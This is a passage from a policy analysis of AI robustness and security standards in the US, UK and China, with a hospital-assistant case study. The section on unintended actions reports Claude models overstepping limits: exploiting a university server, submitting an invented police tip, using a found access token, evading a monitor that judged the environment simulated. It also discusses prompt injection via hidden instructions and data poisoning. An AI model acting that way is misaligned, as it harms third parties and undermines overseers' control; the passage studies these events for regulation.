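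Britain has used this route before, with internet-connected consumer devices. Its 2018 code for them had 13 guidelines and became the basis of ETSI's standard. In April 2024 Britain made rules based on three of the guidelines compulsory: no universal default passwords, a public way to report security flaws, and a stated period of security updates. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

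A similar law on AI should probably begin by requiring things an inspector can check quickly, such as published hashes, a vulnerability reporting policy and records of where training data came from. The duty to withstand attacks would be a poor starting point until someone defines a test for it. In the meantime, the code can spread through contracts, because it requires developers and operators to investigate an outside provider before working with it and recommends ensuring that the provider also follows the code.

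### China's numerical pass marks

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, draws its members from government bodies, research institutes, universities and companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, strongly influences the committee's work. The committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (GB/T 45654-2025) became a national standard in 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year.

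The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But under rules from 2023, a service offered to the public that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The standard supplies the criteria for that assessment. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put questions to the models themselves.

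The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and officials also use it for political stability, so poisoned data and politically unacceptable text both count as security problems. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy and reliability matter most.

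| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

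The provider draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must keep up to date. It can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else.

With these numbers, unlike with a duty to be "appropriately" secure, a company knows when it has done enough and an official can reject a product without a debate. The sample of 1,000 is large enough to separate good services from bad ones. A model will pass about 99% of the time if 92% of its answers are acceptable in the long run, but only about 3% of the time if 88% are.

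The last two rows are especially sensible, because a model that refused everything would pass the fourth test and fail the fifth. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot has to give answers that officials accept. A free country shouldn't copy this use of the rule, but it could use the same pair of limits for medical questions or computer security.

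The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has exactly 50 on each, a model could give unacceptable answers to every question on three of those risks and still score about 92.5% overall, provided it got everything else right. A separate minimum score for each risk would prevent this. The uniform 90% threshold also gives misleading advertisements the same weight as encouragement of terrorism. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with making biological weapons.

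Sampling training data is a weak defence against poisoning. If an attacker slipped 250 poisoned documents into a collection of 10 million, a random sample of 4,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. If it did include one, the reviewer might not recognise it, and the data would pass anyway because the standard tolerates up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample. The keyword check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but they need not contain any forbidden words.

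The pass marks also do not measure resistance to a determined attacker, who can keep rephrasing a question that the provider may have tested only once. The standard includes ordinary security rules, such as keeping the training environment separate from the live service, but sets no comparable pass marks for them. Its numerical requirements are most exact for the model's output, which is what the government most wants to control.

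### How far could the countries recognise each other's tests?

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | NIST writes guidance; the NSA sets a classified threshold; companies write their own frameworks under state law | The government drafted the code; ETSI turned it into a standard | TC260, under government supervision |
| What gets tested | Security controls and, for leading models, hacking ability | Whatever the developer's security assessment covers | Training data and answers, including political content |
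| What follows from failure | A lost contract, or a state fine for breaking a published promise | Nothing directly, though buyers may object | Officials can block a public launch |

Mutual recognition means countries accept each other's test results or certificates, so a company doesn't have to repeat the work. It has worked for other technologies. Countries in the Common Criteria scheme, including Britain and the United States but not China, generally recognise each other's certificates at the lower assurance levels. Singapore and Germany recognise each other's security labels for consumer devices, which both countries base on ETSI's standard.

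Britain and the United States have little to recognise in each other's AI certification yet, because neither issues a general certificate for a model. They could start by recognising individual test results. For example, if a British laboratory hid instructions in 200 CVs and four of the attacks succeeded, an American buyer could use that figure, provided the laboratory stated the model version, the attacks and the effort involved. The two governments' testing institutes already work together, and both received the full set of attacks from Gray Swan's competition. The NSA's benchmark is a poor candidate for recognition because it is classified, so a foreign laboratory can't reproduce it.

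Other countries can't use China's content test in the same way. Chinese officials may expect a chatbot to refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, but an American or British tester would count the refusal as a fault. A developer selling in both markets would have to supply different versions, and a certificate for one would be weak evidence about the other. The security of weights is even harder to check across borders, because the strongest attackers in RAND's scale are states. An American company is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and a Chinese company has the same reason to refuse Americans.

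Robustness to ordinary changes is the best place for the three countries to begin agreeing on standards. All three take part in ISO/IEC's committee on AI, and a program that misses tumours in scans from one manufacturer's machine will miss them whether the machine is in Shanghai or Leeds. Their regulators could agree on how to test for this and accept one another's measurements, even if each set its own limit on how many tumours a program may miss.

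## What must other AI rules do that these standards cannot?

The United States, China and Europe disagree about what chatbots may say, but all three have standards for protecting them from attackers, so robustness and security look like a good place to start regulating AI. This argument assumes that most people share these aims, that testers can partly check compliance, and that other rules depend on robustness and security.

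### The case for security first

Hardly anyone wants thieves to steal an AI model, or wants a model that reads medical scans to fail when a clinic changes its X-ray machine. *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, and its priorities include standards with measurable baselines. But three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias, which helps, but agreement among security specialists is still weak evidence that other people agree.

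People also agree less once the rules become specific. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Someone who accepts this can still support a company's right to guard its secrets, but will object to a law based on the assumption that secrecy is safer.

Ease of testing is no reason to put security ahead of fairness, because unfairness is often just as easy to test. For many security measures, the tests are simple. A laboratory can check a file's fingerprint, list an assistant's permissions or count how many hidden instructions succeed. If a hospital records its patients' sex, it is also simple to compare how often an assistant misses illness in men and women.

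The premise that other rules depend on these standards is more persuasive, since an order to withdraw a model doesn't remove stolen copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. Safeguards also don't protect anyone if any user can get around them with a prompt.

Only some rules depend on security in this way. Anti-discrimination law applies to a hospital that uses a model, whether the model is licensed, stolen or free to download. Security also depends on rules for capability evaluation, because nobody can decide how well a company should guard a model without knowing what the model can do. The argument that other rules depend on security is a good reason to start on security now, but it doesn't justify delaying work on capability evaluation or fairness.

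A robust and secure model can still serve a harmful purpose. A program that picks out protesters in a crowd would be more dangerous to them if it worked in any weather and resisted every attempt to fool it. Preventing this harm takes a law on how people may use AI.

### When Claude broke the rules with no attacker present

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary, gives an example of each:

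- Claude Mythos Preview needed a public tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis. When the tool returned an error, the model extracted code from the server and exploited a software flaw to run its calculation there.
- A Claude model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police department's real online form.
- Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server.
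- Several models used link-shortening services to get round a limit on the length of web addresses in their own browsing tool.

These were ordinary tasks, such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company says the real-world impact was minimal.

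Robustness usually means keeping up performance when conditions change. By that definition, this behaviour isn't a failure and may even count as a success. The university's tool failed, and the model still ran its calculation. A test that counted only finished tasks would rank this model above one that stopped and reported the error. The definition would count this behaviour as a failure only if "performance" included respecting limits set by other people.

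The university was the victim, and its security staff would reasonably call this a break-in by Claude. The issue is not adversarial robustness, because nobody designed the inputs to cause failure, or model security, because nobody tampered with Claude or stole it.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act comes closer because it covers faults in a system's environment, such as a broken tool, but it applies only to high-risk systems. ETSI's rule on minimum permissions could have prevented the police tip, since an agent that is only practising on forms doesn't need to submit a real one. The rule would have helped less with the map site, because the model reached the data through web access it needed for its work. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better permission rules for agents third in importance. The White House accord tells companies to prevent such behaviour, but it includes no test.

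In September, Anthropic assessed four earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet access. The company believes that proper isolation, an ordinary security measure, would have prevented all four. Most of the October cases, by contrast, came from tests that needed the live internet.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

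A standard could test for persistence by giving an agent tasks it cannot finish without breaking a rule, then counting how often it stops and reports that it cannot finish. In one such test by Anthropic, a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rates on real systems may differ, because in another simulation the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

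Incident reporting has to cover whatever such tests miss. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Even a tiny share could matter, because an agent that did something like this once in 10,000 tasks would cause 100 incidents a day if customers gave it a million tasks daily. According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and where these affected the EU.

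Victims also need to be told quickly when an AI system harms them. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works. Customers who need an agent to use the web can't switch off its access. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some cases, but accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The directive will do little to stop a model from breaking into someone else's system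 if companies take it to mean only keeping intruders out of their own.

### One hospital assistant, five failures

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises AI governance for inferring that a whole system is safe because one component, the model, is secure. Other industries already plan for safety and security together. For example, the technical report IEC TR 63069 explains how to combine a standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions with one for preventing attacks. The paper also cites a method by Young and Leveson that starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the constraints that would prevent them. In a hospital, one such loss is a patient being treated too late, whatever the cause.

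Suppose a European hospital buys an assistant built on a general-purpose model. The assistant reads patients' records and referral letters and suggests who should see a specialist first, and a doctor decides. As a medical device, it would normally come under the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028. Assume that they already apply when five things go wrong:

| What happens | Standards that apply | What has to take over |
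|---|---|---|
| A laboratory changes the units in its blood tests | ISO/IEC's robustness methods; later, the European robustness standard | Liability |
| A referral letter contains hidden instructions | The CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft; ETSI's security standard | Data-breach reporting, liability |
| A thief copies the general model's weights | RAND's security levels; the EU Code of Practice | Incident reporting, capability evaluation, pre-release approval |
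| The assistant invents a missing test result | ETSI's rules on testing and logs, but only in part | Incident reporting, liability |
| The assistant ranks patients from one ethnic group too low | The planned European standard on bias | Anti-discrimination law |

#### The new units

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A level of 5 milligrams per decilitre usually means severe kidney failure. If the assistant is set up for micromoles per litre, in which healthy adults have levels of roughly 60 to 110, it will not detect kidney failure from a 5 and may put the patient near the bottom of the list.

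A robustness standard could require the vendor to test how the assistant handles changes of unit and to make it flag implausible values. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* also promises a secure platform where organisations in health and other critical sectors can test AI.

Neither would compensate a patient already harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the manufacturer of a defective assistant without proving negligence. Courts must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, so a clear robustness standard would help patients as well as vendors. The hospital may share the blame under national law if it changed laboratories without telling the vendor.

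#### The referral letter

The hidden instructions tell the assistant to copy other patients' records into its reply. Under the security standards, the vendor should have limited the assistant to the records it needed for each task. If the attack succeeds anyway, the hospital generally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. If the instructions instead injure a patient by delaying treatment, the manufacturer of a defective assistant cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker.

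#### The stolen weights

Neither the hospital nor the assistant's vendor can prevent or detect the theft of the general model. If the model's developer has signed the EU Code of Practice, it must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. It must also give the Office a report on the model and, with some exceptions, update that report at least every six months, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The hospital should hear about the theft too, because the thief can use the copy to prepare attacks on the hospital's assistant.

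The danger to the public depends on what the model can do, which the developer or a government laboratory has to test before release. Third Way, a US think tank, wants to make this testing compulsory and block models that fail. It argues that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable assessments.

The power to block a model leads to disputes if nobody has agreed on the tests. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 days after its launch, citing national security. Anthropic denied that the technique at issue was dangerous, and the government showed almost none of its evidence, according to a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. With agreed tests, both sides would at least have been arguing about the same measurements, though someone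 would still have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

#### The invented result

The assistant can't open an old blood test, so it makes up a plausible number, much as Claude made up a police tip, even though nobody attacked it. Medical-device manufacturers must report serious incidents, including errors that might have caused serious harm, generally within 15 days. But someone has to notice the error first, and ETSI doesn't require the hospital to read its logs.

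#### The biased ranking

An AI system can be accurate, robust and secure but still unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A robustness test could have shown that the program predicted costs equally well in every hospital without revealing this bias.

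EU law prohibits racial discrimination in healthcare, including apparently neutral rules that put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. But patients can't easily challenge a ranking they never see, so someone has to look for bias without waiting for complaints. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require certain organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the high-risk systems it lists. The list includes emergency triage but not ordinary specialist referrals, so the hospital could probably use this assistant without such an assessment, though it should still compare the rankings of different ethnic groups.

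The vendor could truthfully advertise this assistant as robust and secure, and the hospital might then stop looking for bias or invented results. Patients could be worse off than if there were no certificate, if staff would otherwise have checked the assistant's suggestions more carefully. A certificate should therefore list the important failures that nobody tested for, in language a hospital buyer can understand.

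### Rules that small developers can afford

If testing and paperwork cost every vendor €300,000 a year, a company with sales of €1 million would spend 30% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of €1 billion would spend 0.03%. A uniform rule could drive small vendors out of the market and leave hospitals with fewer products to choose from.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It recommends matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity. It judges that compulsory government standards would provide the most security for leading AI models but burden industry most. An industry-run certificate would burden industry less, but companies might weaken its requirements to attract members.

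Rules can vary a developer's duties by its size, its model's abilities or how people use the model. Ball (2025) and a co-author propose regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. This works well for securing weights, because one company network may hold many models. It works less well for the hospital assistant, since a vendor with 20 employees can injure a patient as badly as one with 20,000. Duties to guard weights should therefore depend on the developer and its most capable model, and duties to test an assistant on its use. Governments could help small vendors with free test data and subsidised laboratory time instead of letting them meet a lower standard.

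Developers who publish their weights need different rules, because a duty to suspend users or recall copies would effectively ban publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends several layers of protection, including evaluation before release, records of a model's origin and controls built into chips. Chip controls might help detect very large training runs, but they could not reveal that a hospital's assistant ranks patients unfairly. They would also give great power to whoever operates them. The paper proposes limiting that power through independent audits and rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

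Large companies may welcome regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the rules in state laws such as California's SB 53 and override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). One national rule would be simpler for everyone, and OpenAI already has to obey California's. But a federal law that dealt mainly with catastrophic risks and stopped states from regulating other harms could leave a biased hospital assistant outside both federal and state rules. A federal security standard should set a minimum that states may exceed.

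### Letting outsiders test

Developers can use security as an excuse for too much secrecy. Anthropic built hidden safeguards into Fable 5 that limited its help with developing leading language models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. Before then, researchers testing the model on this kind of work could have mistaken the effect of a safeguard for a lack of ability.

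Some outsiders do get good access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the four hacking incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. But when access depends on an invitation, the developer chooses who investigates and when.

Researchers who test AI models without the developer's invitation need legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. And because it covers research into security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests a hospital assistant for racial bias. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers commit to protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits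 and account suspensions.

Lawmakers could require this protection for every certified product and extend it to tests for unfairness and unprompted errors. In return, researchers would have to avoid real patients' records and give the developer time to fix a security flaw before publishing it. Researchers should be free to publish evidence of a biased ranking immediately, because it gives attackers little help and patients may be losing their places in the queue.
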